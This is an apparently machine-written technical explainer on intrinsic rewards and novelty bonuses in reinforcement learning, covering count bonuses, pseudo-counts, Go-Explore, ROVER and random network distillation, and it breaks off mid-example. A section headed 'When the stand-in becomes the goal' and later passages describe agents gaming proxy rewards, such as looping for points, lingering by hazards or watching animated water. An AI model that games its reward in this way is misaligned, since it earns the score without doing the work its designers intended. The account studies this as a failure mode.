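# Intrinsic rewards for exploration and creativity in AI agents: how novelty bonuses work and where they fail

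## Why an agent may need a reward of its own making

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. An intrinsic reward is a second reward, computed from the agent's own experience rather than its success at the task. It usually encourages exploration by rewarding the agent for reaching unfamiliar situations, meeting outcomes it failed to predict, or getting better at predicting. Researchers use intrinsic rewards mostly in tasks where the ordinary reward comes too rarely for the agent to learn from it. Some also hope, much more ambitiously, that rewarding an agent for novelty will make it creative.

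### How an agent learns from reward

At every step the agent receives a description of its situation, called the state, chooses an action, and gets back a new state and a reward. *Gymnasium* (Towers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2024) describes an open-source library that gives this exchange a standard form. Its `reset` function starts a new attempt, or episode, and its `step` function carries out one action and returns the new state and reward. The reward function defines the task. If an agent in a maze gets a reward at the exit, its task is to reach the exit, and the reward is its only information about what its designer wants.

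Training adjusts the agent's policy, its rule for choosing actions, to raise the expected return. The return is the sum of the rewards in an episode, with later ones counting for less: r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. A reward of 1 on the twentieth step adds about 0.83 to the return if γ is 0.99, but about 0.14 if γ is 0.9. Training makes actions more likely if they lead to a higher return than the agent's usual one, and makes the rest less likely. This works only if some returns are higher than others.

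### Twenty doors

Suppose a corridor has 20 junctions, each with a left and a right door. One door leads on and the other returns the agent to the entrance. The only reward lies behind the twentieth correct door. An untrained agent that picks doors at random gets all 20 right with probability (1/2)²⁰, or about once in 1,048,576 tries. A try lasts about two choices on average, so the agent makes roughly 2.1 million choices on average before it first reaches the reward. Even after 1,048,576 tries, there is a 37% chance that it has never reached the reward.

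Until the agent reaches the reward, it learns nothing. An attempt that fails at the nineteenth junction has a return of zero, the same as one that fails at the first. With ten more junctions, the chance of success would fall below one in a billion.

Researchers use problems very similar to this artificial corridor as tests. *Efficient exploration with Double Uncertain Value Networks* (2017) describes a chain of states in which any wrong action ends the episode, and compares it to Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game notorious for its distant rewards. In *Deep Exploration via Randomized Value Functions*, Osband, Van Roy and colleagues (2017) analyse a similar problem in two dimensions. A boat starts in the top left corner of an N by N grid, drops one row per step, and steers left or right towards a chest in the bottom right corner. Random steering reaches the chest with probability (1/2)ᴺ. For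 N = 50, reaching it once takes an expected 2⁵⁰ episodes, or over a quadrillion.

An agent that seeks out what it does not yet know can master the same grid within N episodes. The corridor is just as easy for such an agent, because each junction has two doors and one failure there reveals the right one. If the agent remembers its failures, it needs at most 21 tries, and 11 on average.

Many algorithms explore by taking the best-known action most of the time and a random one occasionally. Osband and colleagues show that this does not help much with the boat, because the agent must still complete the whole sequence by chance in a single attempt. Trying an action only when it is expected to provide immediate information is not enough either. In their grid, each move towards the chest carries a small penalty. Once the agent knows which action leads towards the chest from the first cell, it can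 learn nothing more there, so it stops going that way. The agent needs a reason to pass through familiar cells on the way to unfamiliar ones, a behaviour Osband and colleagues call deep exploration.

Small nearby rewards can be worse than none. *Space-sampled Value Decay* (2026) describes a test problem called RiverSwim, in which an agent earns 5 each time it chooses left at the near end of a river and 10,000 each time it chooses right at the far end. It can reach the far end only by swimming against the current. Staying at the near end earns 1,000 over a 200-step episode, so the agent has plenty of reward to learn from, but nearly all of it reinforces staying there.

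People cope with this sort of problem fairly well. In *Novelty is not surprise* (Xu, Modirshanechi et al., 2021), 12 participants clicked through a hidden network of ten images to reach a goal image, with no sign of progress along the way. They took 118 actions on average, while random clicking would have taken about 10,000. A model in which participants sought out images they had seen less often explained their choices better than the alternatives tested.

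### The reward wrapper

The reward that the environment or designer gives for doing the task is the task reward (the literature also says extrinsic reward). A reward computed from the agent's own experience or internal models is a derived reward, or intrinsic reward, and when it is there to draw the agent towards unfamiliar states, it is an exploration bonus. The usual way to combine them is a weighted sum:

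r = e + βi

Here e is the task reward, i the derived reward, and β a weight that the designer picks. *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Caron, Hicks and Mavroudis, 2025) uses the same sum with a weight that can shrink during training. Training maximises the return, which now includes the bonus, so a bonus at the twelfth junction also raises the value of the correct door at the first. In the corridor, an agent with a bonus for new junctions can learn from the first try that gets past a door. It will need more than 11 tries, since training changes a policy only gradually, but it no longer has to guess correctly 20 times in a row before it has a reward to learn from.

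Programmers normally add the bonus with a reward wrapper, a piece of code between environment and agent that changes the reward and leaves the environment as it is. A wrapper that pays for rarely visited states looks like this:

```
counts = empty table               # persists across episodes

function step(action):
    state, e, done = environment.step(action)
    counts[state] = counts[state] + 1
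    i = 1 / sqrt(counts[state])
    return state, e + beta * i, done
```

The wrapper passes the agent's action to the environment and receives the new state and the task reward. It stores one number per state. It then gives the agent the unaltered state and the combined reward. With β = 0.1, the agent receives a reward of 0.05 on its fourth visit to a state that has no task reward.

The simplest wrappers need no memory. The Farama Foundation's *Reward Wrappers* page, in the Gymnasium documentation, describes a class whose `reward` method takes the environment's reward and returns a modified one, for instance doubled or clipped to a range. An exploration bonus also depends on where the agent is, so MiniGrid, a collection of small grid mazes, builds its `PositionBonus` on a more general class. The code, in the Farama Foundation's *Source code for minigrid.wrappers*, nearly matches the pseudocode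 above. In its worked example, the agent spends two steps on one square and the bonus falls from 1.0 to 0.707. The code never clears the counts when an episode ends. It also accepts a `scale` setting, the equivalent of β, but ignores it and always uses 1.

In *Minding Motivation*, Villalobos-Arias, Forbes and colleagues (2025) trained agents in five MiniGrid mazes, ten runs each. In the hardest, a large map where the agent must find a key and unlock a door before it can reach the goal, agents with a plain count bonus learned the task in four of ten runs. Agents with no bonus never learned it, and neither did agents with either of two other common bonuses, so the choice of bonus matters.

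With a bonus that has memory, the reward for the same action in the same state changes over time, but the standard guarantees that training will converge assume a fixed reward rule. *Improving Intrinsic Exploration by Creating Stationary Objectives* (Creus Castanyer, Romoff and Berseth, 2023) compares the agent to someone whose reward depends on whether the step number is odd or even, but who has no clock. The rule is regular, yet the reward seems to change for no reason. The same problem affects any bonus that comes from a neural network still in training, such as random network distillation, which rewards the agent according to one network's errors in imitating another. The paper's solution is to include the counts in the state the agent sees. The reward then becomes a fixed function of that state, but the agent has a much larger set of states to learn about. In the paper's experiments,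 the benefit outweighed this drawback in both small mazes and larger 3D environments.

### Novelty, surprise and learning progress

Barto, Mirolli and Baldassarre (2013) argue in *Novelty or Surprise?* that novelty and surprise, which papers often treat as the same thing, require different mechanisms. To detect novelty, an agent must compare what it sees with a memory of what it has seen. Surprise requires an expectation, which even a familiar event can violate.

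Xu and colleagues illustrate the difference between novelty and surprise with a missing fridge. You come home and the fridge is gone because your room-mate has sent it off for repair. The kitchen is novel because you have never seen it without a fridge, and surprising because you expected one. If your room-mate had warned you, it would still be novel but no longer surprising. If the fridge comes back a week early, you are surprised even though the kitchen looks as it has for years.

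Learning progress is the rate at which your predictions improve. Suppose your room-mate starts removing the fridge every Tuesday. The first few times surprise you, but then you notice the pattern and your predictions get better. Learning progress is high while you are working out the routine and zero once you know it. Suppose instead that your room-mate tosses a coin each morning to decide whether to remove the fridge. You soon learn that the odds are even. After that, every morning is equally surprising, but learning progress is zero because your predictions can't improve any further.

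The novelty of a state s is −log p(s), where p(s) is the share of past experience that the agent has spent in s. Xu and colleagues add one imaginary visit per state, so that a state the agent has never seen has a large but finite novelty. Surprise is −log p(s′ | s, a), where p is now the probability that the agent's model gave to the next state s′ after action a in state s. *Novelty as a drive of human exploration in complex stochastic environments* compares both with a third quantity, information gain, which measures how much the new observation changes the agent's model. Information gain is closely related to learning progress. On the coin-toss mornings, surprise stays at one bit while information gain falls towards zero.

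The two versions of the fridge story also separate two kinds of prediction error. The error that comes from not knowing about Tuesdays is reducible, because more data removes it, while the error in predicting a fair coin is irreducible. Caron and colleagues use the statisticians' terms, epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty. A reward for raw surprise rewards both, which leads to the noisy TV problem, where a surprise-seeking agent is drawn to signals that stay random forever. Jürgen Schmidhuber and his co-workers tried early on to avoid this with a "curiosity reward". As Barto and colleagues recount, it gives the agent a reward where its beliefs are still changing, and none where it has learned all it can or there is nothing to learn. The measure behind that reward later acquired the name "Bayesian surprise", so the term a paper uses does not always show what its code computes.

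Rarity can mislead an agent as well. Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026), in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?*, imagine a machine whose alarm rings once after an unknown delay, or never. The machine also has a colourful display that responds to button presses with random digits and colours, following a rule the agent already knows. At startup the agent must permanently choose between keeping the display and turning it off to inspect the machine, which reveals whether the alarm will ever ring. They prove that every policy that maximises their version of a count bonus over 64 steps or more keeps the display, as does every policy that maximises discounted surprise. The result covers only perfect maximisers in one example built for the purpose, and an agent in training may behave differently. Still, it shows that the fault can lie in the reward itself, in which case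 better training would not fix it.

### When the stand-in becomes the goal

The designer wants the agent to find the key and open the door, and rewards it for reaching rarely visited squares only because visits are easy to count and those squares often lie on the way. A measurable stand-in for the real goal is called a proxy reward. Reward hacking means earning a high reward without achieving what the reward was meant to measure. It happens with task rewards too. In 2016, an OpenAI agent in the boat-racing game CoastRunners scored higher by looping through three targets than by finishing the race.

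A derived reward gives an agent one more thing to hack. Villalobos-Arias and colleagues describe agents from earlier work that stayed beside hazards in a game because such moments are rare and so kept triggering the bonus. The researchers who found this behaviour named it "dancing with skulls". Villalobos-Arias and colleagues found a milder problem in their own tests, on a map of four connected rooms that agents could learn without any help. All three bonuses they tried lowered the average task reward, and the agents did not cover noticeably more of the map. They think the extra reward probably distracted the agents from the goal. Caron and colleagues note more generally that a bonus that never fades can leave the final policy biased away from the best one for the task.

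### A name from psychology

Baldassarre, Stafford and colleagues (2014), in *Intrinsic motivations and open-ended development in animals, humans, and robots*, trace the term "intrinsic motivation" to a 1950 study by Harry Harlow and co-workers, in which rhesus monkeys worked at mechanical puzzles for long periods with no food or other reward. The leading theory of the day, that animals act to correct bodily imbalances such as hunger, could not explain this. Daniel Berlyne later linked such behaviour to novelty, complexity and surprise, Robert White to gaining competence, and Richard Ryan and Edward Deci to setting one's own goals.

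The machine version shares the name and some of the ideas, but it is still a number that a designer defined, or "an engineered reward", as *Intrinsic Rewards for Maintenance, Approach, Avoidance, and Achievement Goal Types* puts it. Somebody decided to count squares, divide by the square root of the count, and set β to 0.1. An agent that pursues this reward may look curious, but the formula is no evidence that it enjoys anything.

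Baldassarre and colleagues list artistic creativity and scientific discovery among the things that intrinsic motivation supports in people, which is part of why novelty bonuses interest those who want creative machines. The usual working definition of creativity requires both novelty and value. A correct proof copied from a textbook is therefore not creative, despite its value. The wrapper above would reward a page of random letters, which is almost certainly new but also almost certainly worthless.

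## Counting visits and rewarding new regions

The count-based wrapper described earlier gives a bonus of β/√n, where n is the number of visits to the current state. With β = 1, the bonus is 1 on the first visit, 0.5 on the fourth and 0.1 on the hundredth.

The square root comes from sampling error. If a state gives random rewards, the agent has to estimate their average from samples, and the error in an average of n samples shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n. The bonus adds a margin of that size to the estimate, so the agent values each state at about the highest average consistent with its samples. Nedergaard and Morales Araya (2026), in *An Information-Geometric Approach to Artificial Curiosity*, trace the bonus to this principle, known as optimism in the face of uncertainty. The agent gains if the state is good; otherwise, the visit narrows the error, the bonus falls and the agent goes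 elsewhere.

A bonus can also fade too fast. *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation* (Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2016) compares two earlier results. Alexander Strehl and Michael Littman used the square-root bonus in an algorithm that counts each action in each state separately, and proved a limit on how far its behaviour falls short of the best possible. Zico Kolter and Andrew Ng proved that no bonus of β/n or less can give such a guarantee, however large β is. With such a bonus, an agent that gets a few unlucky results in a good state may stop returning before it learns that the state is good.

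### Counting states that never repeat

A table of visit counts works in a maze with a few hundred squares. But in an Atari game the state is a picture, and one changed pixel makes it a different state. The agent rarely sees the same picture twice, so nearly every frame counts as new.

Bellemare and colleagues replaced the count with a pseudo-count, an estimate of how often the agent has effectively seen a state, given the similar states it has seen. The estimate relies on a density model, a program that learns from past frames how probable any frame is. Let ρ be the probability the model assigns to a frame just before the agent observes it, and ρ′ the probability it assigns to the same frame just after. A familiar frame barely changes the model, so ρ′ is close to ρ, whereas for an unfamiliar frame ρ′ is proportionally much larger than ρ.

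To turn this change into a count, pretend that both probabilities came from an ordinary table, with N̂ visits to this state out of n̂ visits in total:

ρ = N̂ / n̂  and  ρ′ = (N̂ + 1) / (n̂ + 1)

Solving the two equations for N̂ gives

N̂ = ρ(1 − ρ′) / (ρ′ − ρ)

Suppose the density is 0.10 before the observation and 0.11 after. The pseudo-count is 0.10 × 0.89 / 0.01 = 8.9, as if the agent had seen this state 8.9 times in 89 visits. If the density had risen only to 0.101, the pseudo-count would have been 89.9. With β = 1, the bonus is about 0.34 in the first case and 0.11 in the second.

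Bellemare and colleagues tried the method on Freeway, a game in which a chicken crosses a busy road. They made the agent wait for 250,000 frames, press "up" for 250,000, and then repeat both phases. The pseudo-count for reaching the far side was almost zero at the first crossing and grew with later ones, even though the cars were in different places each time. It also rose slightly during the second wait, when the chicken was not crossing, because the images of the chicken at the start and at the far side overlap heavily. By the end, the chicken had been at the start about 140,000 times and at the far side 1,285 times. The pseudo-counts were a fraction of these numbers and their ratio was wrong, but the pseudo-count for the start was correctly the higher of the two.

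Pseudo-counts also connect counting with learning progress. The quantity log ρ′ − log ρ measures how much the model's prediction of a frame has improved (about 0.095 in the example). The paper proves that information gain is never larger than this quantity, which is never larger than 1/N̂ (0.112 in the example). A bonus equal to information gain therefore fades at least as fast as 1/N̂. With ordinary counts, Kolter and Ng's result applies, so the agent may explore too little.

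Most published agents scored close to zero on the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge. In 2016, an agent that received a bonus of 0.05/√(N̂ + 0.01), or 0.5 for a completely new frame, learned to get through 15 of the first level's 24 rooms within 50 million frames. One run consistently scored 6,600 points by 100 million frames. Across 60 Atari games, a standard learning algorithm called A3C failed to do 50% better than random play in 15, and adding the bonus cut that number to ten.

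The method doesn't define when two frames should count as similar. That depends on the density model, and a model that predicts pixels well may group frames in ways that have little to do with progress in the game.

### Four ways to reward a region

Designers can also group the states themselves, into regions such as rooms or map squares, and reward the agent according to the region it is in. The agent's behaviour then depends heavily on when it receives the reward.

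When an agent earns a reward only the first time it enters a region, it gains by reaching new regions quickly. If the program clears its record of visited regions after each episode, the agent can earn the same rewards again in the next one, so training favours a route that passes through many regions. If the program keeps the record, the agent can earn each region's reward only once in all of training, and one success may not be enough for it to learn the way there.

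A reward that shrinks with each visit gives the agent more chances to learn and also favours spreading visits across regions. With the square-root bonus and β = 1, an agent earns a total of 18.6 from a hundred visits to one region, but 34.6 from 25 visits to each of four regions.

Suppose the designer wants the agent to explore the east wing of a building, and gives it a reward of 1 for every step it spends there. The agent will go there and stay. If γ is 0.99, staying forever is worth 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100, and every step outside loses a reward. Because the reward never fades, the agent has no reason to leave or to look around the rest of the wing. Any reward that never runs out has this weakness. Mudireddy and Patibandla (2026), in *PokeRL*, trained agents to play the Game Boy game Pokémon Red and found some of them pacing between two tiles, because each move earned a small reward. They added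 something close to a count bonus in reverse, with a small penalty once the agent had visited a tile more than three times in an episode and a larger one after five. Together with penalties for repetitive movement and button presses, this cut the share of episodes with heavy looping from 41.2% to 4.7%. The penalties target much the same behaviour that the measure counts as looping, so the drop is little evidence that the agents explored better.

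The remaining option is to reward the entropy of the agent's occupancy, which measures how evenly it divides its time:

H = −Σ p log p

Here p is the share of time the policy spends in a region, and the sum runs over all regions. Suppose an agent spends 0.7 of its time in one room and 0.1 in each of three others. The first room contributes 0.25 and the others 0.23 each, so the entropy is 0.94 nats, the unit for natural logarithms. Four equal shares give 1.39 nats, the highest possible value for four regions. An agent that maximises entropy has to keep visiting all four rooms, because neglecting one lowers it.

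No fixed list of rewards per room can produce this behaviour reliably. With fixed rewards, one of the best policies always takes the same action in the same state, but an agent that wants to see both sides of a fork must sometimes go left and sometimes right. The entropy objective in effect gives each room a reward of −log p, which changes with the policy. In the uneven case, a step in the crowded room is worth 0.36 and a step in any of the others 2.30. Once the shares are equal, every step is worth 1.39 and the agent gains nothing by shifting its time. (Maximum entropy reinforcement learning, despite its name, usually rewards randomness in the agent's actions, which need not take it anywhere new.)

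Nedergaard and Morales Araya show that count bonuses and entropy maximisation belong to one family. They require the reward to depend on the agent's information about the environment, not on how that information is encoded. They prove that the reward must then be a strictly concave function of 1/p, meaning that it rises with diminishing returns as a state gets rarer. Both log(1/p), from entropy, and √(1/p), from the count bonus, are such functions. The proof applies to changes of encoding that lose no information, so it doesn't cover merging two regions into one, which can change which places count as rare.

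### What counts as new

If a whole house is one region, an agent that opens a drawer and finds a key gets no credit for finding something new. If every distinct picture is a region, every step is new, so the agent gets the same bonus wherever it goes and the bonus no longer guides it.

Pokémon Red, a game in which the player explores a world, catches creatures and fights battles, shows both problems. The programmer Peter Whidden trained agents to play it. According to GamesRadar's *AI spends 7,000 hours beating Pokemon Red's first gym*, the agents earned a reward whenever the screen looked noticeably different from what they had seen. This measure of novelty was so fine that it rewarded the movement of animated water, so agents stood and watched it. They also ran from battles, which kept them from reaching new scenery. Later they got deep into a cave called Mt. Moon but never found the way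 out. Its passages look much alike, so the measure was probably too coarse to reward progress there.

The second version of PWhiddy's *PokemonRedExperiments* replaced the screen comparison with a reward for visiting new map coordinates. Agents trained with this version reach Cerulean City, on the far side of Mt. Moon. The version also made other changes, so the coordinate reward may not fully explain this result.

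Pleines, Addis and colleagues tested the coordinate reward more carefully in *Pokémon Red via Reinforcement Learning* (2025). Their agent earned 0.005 for each coordinate it had not yet visited in the current episode, and 2 for each event, such as winning a battle against a trainer, so one event was worth 400 new coordinates. This agent beat Brock, the first gym leader, and reached Mt. Moon in 97% of attempts. With no coordinate reward, it reached none of the milestones. With a coordinate reward ten times as large, it rarely beat Brock, because it avoided battles and menus to save steps for walking. The regions were the same in all three cases, so choosing sensible regions is not enough if the reward for visiting them is too small or too large.

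Rewarding new coordinates also fails to encourage discoveries that involve no new ground. In one quest, the player must do three things in the right order inside a small house. Once the agent has walked across the floor, it earns no more coordinate reward there. In a version of the game with faster text and no battle animations, 71% of agents visited the house but only 19% finished the quest. Among agents with a memory, 49% reached the nearby city and 48% finished the quest. Forgetting which steps they had done was probably a bigger problem for the other agents than a lack of novelty.

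An agent that earns a reward for new places also needs to know where it has been, and the game screen doesn't show that. Pleines and colleagues gave their agents a small map of visited squares, known as a visited mask. *Observations*, a set of design notes from a Pokémon Red project, explains that agents without one were more likely to revisit the same areas and never progress. The mask works for the same reason as adding visit counts to the agent's state, the remedy that Creus Castanyer and colleagues tested. Mudireddy and Patibandla compared agents with and without a mask over 300,000 steps each. They report that the mask raised the average number of distinct positions per episode from 34.2 to 48.1 and coverage of the starting town from 12% to 41%. It is hard to see how coverage could more than triple when the number of positions rose by a factor of about 1.4, so the first result is safer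 to rely on.

### Losing the way back

Suppose a junction leads to two rooms, each with a bonus that fades with visits. The agent happens to go left, earns the bonus and learns to keep going left. When the left room's bonus fades below the right room's, the policy switches. The two visit counts may be equal by the end of training, although the policy mostly chose one room at any given time. After 10,000 visits to each, both bonuses have fallen to 0.01 and the agent has little reason to visit either.

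A fading bonus is convenient if a task reward can take over, because the bonus stops distracting the agent. It does harm if the agent still has more to find. Uber's *Montezuma’s Revenge Solved by Go-Explore, a New Algorithm for Hard-Exploration Problems* gives the example of an agent between two mazes. The agent explores part of the west maze, then wanders by chance into the east maze and finds many new places there. By the time it has finished the east maze, training may have overwritten what it knew about the west. The unexplored half of the west maze still has its full bonus, but the corridors leading there no longer have any. The trip would still be worthwhile to an agent that looks far enough ahead, but only if it remembers that there is something left to find.

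*First return, then explore* (2020) calls this problem detachment, meaning the agent loses track of interesting places to explore from. It distinguishes this from derailment, in which the agent's own exploration prevents it from returning to a place it has already reached. Suppose returning takes 100 exact moves and the agent explores by making a wrong move 5% of the time. The chance of returning without a wrong move is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%.

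*Go-Explore* (2019) introduced an algorithm that deals with both problems by keeping an archive. It groups game states into cells and stores a sequence of actions that leads to each one. The algorithm repeatedly picks a cell, returns the agent to it, lets the agent explore from there and adds any new cells to the archive. A cell stays in the archive however often the agent has visited it, which prevents detachment. The agent doesn't experiment while returning to a cell, which prevents derailment.

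*TopoExplore* (2026) describes how the original algorithm chooses cells and returns to them. The probability of choosing a cell depends on how often the program has seen it, how often it has chosen it, and how often it has chosen it since the cell last led to a new one. It also depends on which of the four neighbouring cells are already in the archive. To return to a cell, the program either restores a saved copy of the game or replays the stored actions, which works only if the game responds identically each time. Replaying also uses up steps, so if an episode lasts 100 steps and the cell is 80 steps away, the agent has 20 left for exploring.

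One unexpected event can make a stored sequence of actions useless, so the first version of Go-Explore had a second phase, which Uber calls robustification, to train a policy that could reproduce the best sequences under less predictable conditions. Go-Explore later beat the previous best results on all the Atari games known for hard exploration. The first version relied on restoring saved copies of the game, which a robot cannot do with a real room. Later versions trained a policy to travel back to a chosen cell, which removes that restriction but gives the agent another skill to learn. The archive also depends on how the game is divided into cells, and a bad division causes the same problems as it does for a novelty bonus.

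### Covering the ground and continuing to cover it

An archive stores discoveries outside the policy. In *Reward-free Pretraining for Reinforcement Learning via Occupancy Coverage Maximization*, Pratticò, Novelli and colleagues (2026) want the policy to keep visiting the regions it has discovered. They train an agent to prepare it for a task that nobody has specified yet. Visiting every region once may be enough if the designer can later compute the task reward from stored experience. But if the agent learns about the reward only by reaching the goal, the stored data won't help much, and the final policy has to visit every region again.

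ROVER spreads out a policy's discounted occupancy, which is the probability of finding the agent in each state when it is stopped after a random number of steps. The number of steps averages 99 when the discount factor γ is 0.99. ROVER minimises the probability that two independent stops find the agent in the same state. This probability is Σp², where p is the occupancy of each state. For four states, it is 0.52 if the occupancies are 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, and 0.25 if they are equal.

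In larger environments ROVER also penalises stops in similar states, using a similarity measure learned from experience. This avoids hard boundaries between regions, though a poor measure would still spread the agent's time badly. In unexplored areas the learned model has no data, so its predicted probabilities are close to zero, which would count as perfectly spread out. ROVER therefore assigns the missing probability to an imaginary "sink" state and penalises it. When the researchers discarded old data after each round, a policy without the sink kept moving back and forth among the first few rooms. With the sink, it reached further rooms and continued to cover the earlier ones.

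In a map with a central room and side rooms, several of the methods compared with ROVER visited different areas over the course of training, but at any given moment their policies often concentrated on one area instead of continuing to visit them all. In two other gridworlds, ROVER's finished policy could cover the whole map again in about a tenth of the steps ROVER needed to explore it from scratch.

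They also tested final policies in a U-shaped maze, where the agent pushes a ball around. The results below are the average percentage of the maze that each policy covered in 50 attempts.

| Method | What it rewards | Agent sees pixels | Agent sees position and velocity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random actions | Nothing | 76% | 76% |
| Random network distillation | Errors in imitating another network | 24% | 48% |
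| MAXENT | Entropy of occupancy | 17% | 20% |
| CIC | Distinguishable skills | 20% | 82% |
| ROVER | Spread of occupancy | 81% | 83% |

ROVER came first in both columns, but random actions did better than most of the trained agents. ROVER beat random actions by only five to seven percentage points, in a small maze where random movement works well. The test also measured coverage only by the ball's position, which is what ROVER was set to spread out. MAXENT's poor result is perhaps more informative, because it shows that a good objective doesn't help much if the training method can't keep a policy that meets it. MAXENT aims directly at even occupancy, but its final policy covered a fifth of the maze or less.

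Even coverage may also be the wrong aim, because an action with unpredictable results needs more trials than one that always does the same thing. Gu, Mitra and Javidi (2026), in *From Relative Entropy to Minimax*, let the designer give each action in each state a weight, μ, for its importance or difficulty. The incentive to try that action more often is (μ/d)^ρ, where d is its current occupancy and ρ controls how strongly the agent favours neglected options. With equal weights, the incentive for an option with an occupancy of 0.1 is 7 times that for one with 0.7 when ρ is 1, and 49 times when ρ is 2. As ρ grows, the objective comes to depend only on the worst-covered option. The paper's algorithm assumes that the agent already knows how the environment responds to every action, so in this form it doesn't address how to discover an unknown environment.

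### Occupancy as an end in itself

So far, spreading out has been a way to find rewards or prepare for a task. The maximum occupancy principle reverses this. As Kiefer (2025), in *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization*, explains, it treats rewards such as food as useful because they keep the agent alive and able to continue moving through many possible paths. The agent maximises the expected value of

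Σ γᵗ [α H(A | sₜ) + β H(S′ | sₜ, aₜ)]

The first entropy measures how varied the agent's actions are in its current state. The second measures how unpredictable the next state is after the chosen action. The weights α and β set the importance of the two entropies, and this β is unrelated to the weight on an exploration bonus.

With α = 1 and β = 0, an agent that chooses evenly among four actions earns 1.39 per step. If it does so forever and γ is 0.99, its total discounted reward is about 139. A dead agent has no choices and earns nothing, so the agent has a reason to find food and avoid cliffs even without a direct reward for either. Kiefer cites simulations in which such agents explored vigorously and still behaved as if they had goals.

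A maximum occupancy agent can take many different paths without covering many places, because its formula keeps no record of where it has been. In the corridor with 20 junctions, the agent always has two doors to choose from, whether or not it is making progress. As long as the corridor continues, it can do no better than choose at random, like the untrained agent that needs about a million tries. It would even have a reason to avoid the last door if going through it ended its activity. Setting β above zero introduces the noisy TV problem.

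Kiefer's main objection is that the principle assumes part of what it is meant to explain. The agent appears to value survival because its world model defines which states leave it free to act. Kiefer argues that this division of states already contains a kind of survival instinct, and that the agent's apparent goals depend on it. In the example above, the agent avoids the cliff because somebody decided that a dead agent has no actions. If the model gave it four actions at the bottom of the cliff, the first entropy term would give it no reason to stay away from the edge.

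## Random network distillation, step by step

A pseudo-count needs a density model, and good density models for images are hard to build and slow to run across many copies of a game. *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) proposed a bonus that needs no estimate of how common a frame is. It relies on neural networks' tendency to make smaller errors on inputs that resemble their training data.

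### Imitating a random network

The method uses two networks. The target network has random weights that never change. It turns each picture into a list of numbers, which have no particular meaning, but the same picture always gives the same list. The predictor network receives the same picture and learns to produce the same list. The bonus is the squared error:

i = ‖f̂(x) − f(x)‖²

Here x is the new observation, f the target and f̂ the predictor. "Distillation" is the usual term for training one network to imitate another. The imitation is useful only because the predictor's errors show which pictures it has had little training on. The input need not be a picture. *Decoupling Exploration from Optimization in RLVR* (2026) uses the internal activations of a language model.

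Burda and colleagues tested the idea on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. They trained predictors on mixtures of zeros and one other digit, varying the share of each but keeping the total number of images fixed. The zeros stood for states an agent has seen many times, and the other digit for states it has rarely seen. Predictors trained on more examples of the other digit had smaller errors on new examples of it.

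The test also showed that ordinary training did not produce a perfect imitation of the target. Such a predictor is possible, since an exact copy of the target would qualify, but it would make no errors on any picture, old or new, so the bonus would vanish everywhere.

### From error to reward

The raw error would make a poor reward, so the full algorithm has several more parts:

```
target    = network with random weights     # never trained
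predictor = second network                  # trained throughout

repeat:
    play 128 steps in each of 128 copies of the game
    for each new observation x:
        z = clip((x - mean) / deviation, -5, 5)
        i = squared distance(predictor(z), target(z))
    divide every i by the running deviation of bonus returns
    update the policy, using task rewards and bonuses
    train the predictor on a random quarter of the observations
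```

The target's weights are frozen, so it cannot adapt to the scale of its inputs. If the inputs vary too little, it gives nearly the same output for every picture. The program therefore subtracts each pixel's running average, divides by its running standard deviation and clips the result to between −5 and 5. For a pixel with an average brightness of 100 and a standard deviation of 10, a brightness of 130 becomes 3. A brightness of 180 would become 8, so the program clips it to 5. Clipping matters most for pixels that hardly change, because dividing by a tiny deviation can turn even a small change into a very large number. An agent acting at random supplies the first averages before training begins.

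The errors differ in size from game to game and shrink as the predictor learns, so a bonus weight that suits one game or stage of training may not suit another. Dividing the errors by a running standard deviation of the discounted sums of bonuses puts the errors on a similar scale. Burda and colleagues then gave the task reward a weight of 2 and the bonus a weight of 1, equivalent to β = 0.5.

Returns normally stop at the end of an episode, but the bonus returns continue past "game over". Burda and colleagues give the example of Alice, a player attempting a difficult manoeuvre to reach what may be a secret room. If her return stopped when the game ended, failing would mean losing everything she might still discover, so she might not try. But she can play again, so she loses only the time it takes to get back. Task returns still stop at "game over", because otherwise an agent could collect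 an easy reward near the start, die on purpose and repeat this forever.

The agent learns with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which scores actions by comparing returns with an estimate of the expected return from that state. Because the task and bonus returns stop at different points, the network estimates them with two separate outputs, called value heads, and the program adds the results. Two heads did slightly worse than one when both returns stopped at "game over", so their advantage is that they allow the returns to stop at different points.

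Two heads also allow two discount factors. In Montezuma's Revenge, rewards can be hundreds of steps apart even for a perfect player. A reward 300 steps away keeps 74% of its value if γ is 0.999, but only 5% if γ is 0.99. Raising γ from 0.99 to 0.999 for the task reward greatly improved the scores, but raising it for the bonus as well made them worse.

The predictor trains on only a quarter of the observations because it would otherwise learn too quickly. The bonuses might then disappear before the policy had learned to follow them.

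In its account of the method, OpenAI reports that seemingly small details determined whether an agent never left the first room or could pass the first level. One bug let the task returns continue past "game over", and the researchers found it only because the value estimates looked suspiciously periodic.

### Why predictions fail

Burda and colleagues list four sources of prediction error:

- The predictor has seen too few similar examples.
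- The correct answer is partly random.
- The predictor lacks necessary information, or is too simple to represent the answer.
- Training fails to find the best predictor available.

Prediction error indicates novelty only when it comes from a shortage of examples. An agent that predicts the next frame of a game can also fail because the game is random or because the current frame doesn't show everything that matters. Random network distillation is meant to remove errors caused by randomness or an inadequate model. The target's output depends only on the picture, which the predictor also receives, and a predictor with the same architecture can in principle represent the target exactly. Imperfect training still causes some error, so the bonus isn't a pure measure of novelty.

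OpenAI describes random network distillation as immune to the noisy TV problem, but its account leaves out imperfect training. In *Flipping Coins to Estimate Pseudocounts for Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, Lobel, Bagaria and Konidaris (2023) found that the performance of random network distillation fell faster than that of their own method when they made a game's transitions noisier.

### A small linear example

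A version with two weights shows how the bonus fades and what it can miss. Each state is described by two features, x₁ and x₂, and the target is 3x₁ + x₂. The predictor has the same form, but both its weights start at zero.

Begin with the states (1, 0) and (0, 1). This is a one-hot description, in which each state has a feature of its own. Suppose each visit to one of these states closes a tenth of the gap between the prediction and the target. For (1, 0), the gap shrinks from 3 to 2.7, then to 2.43, and so on. The bonus is the square of the gap:

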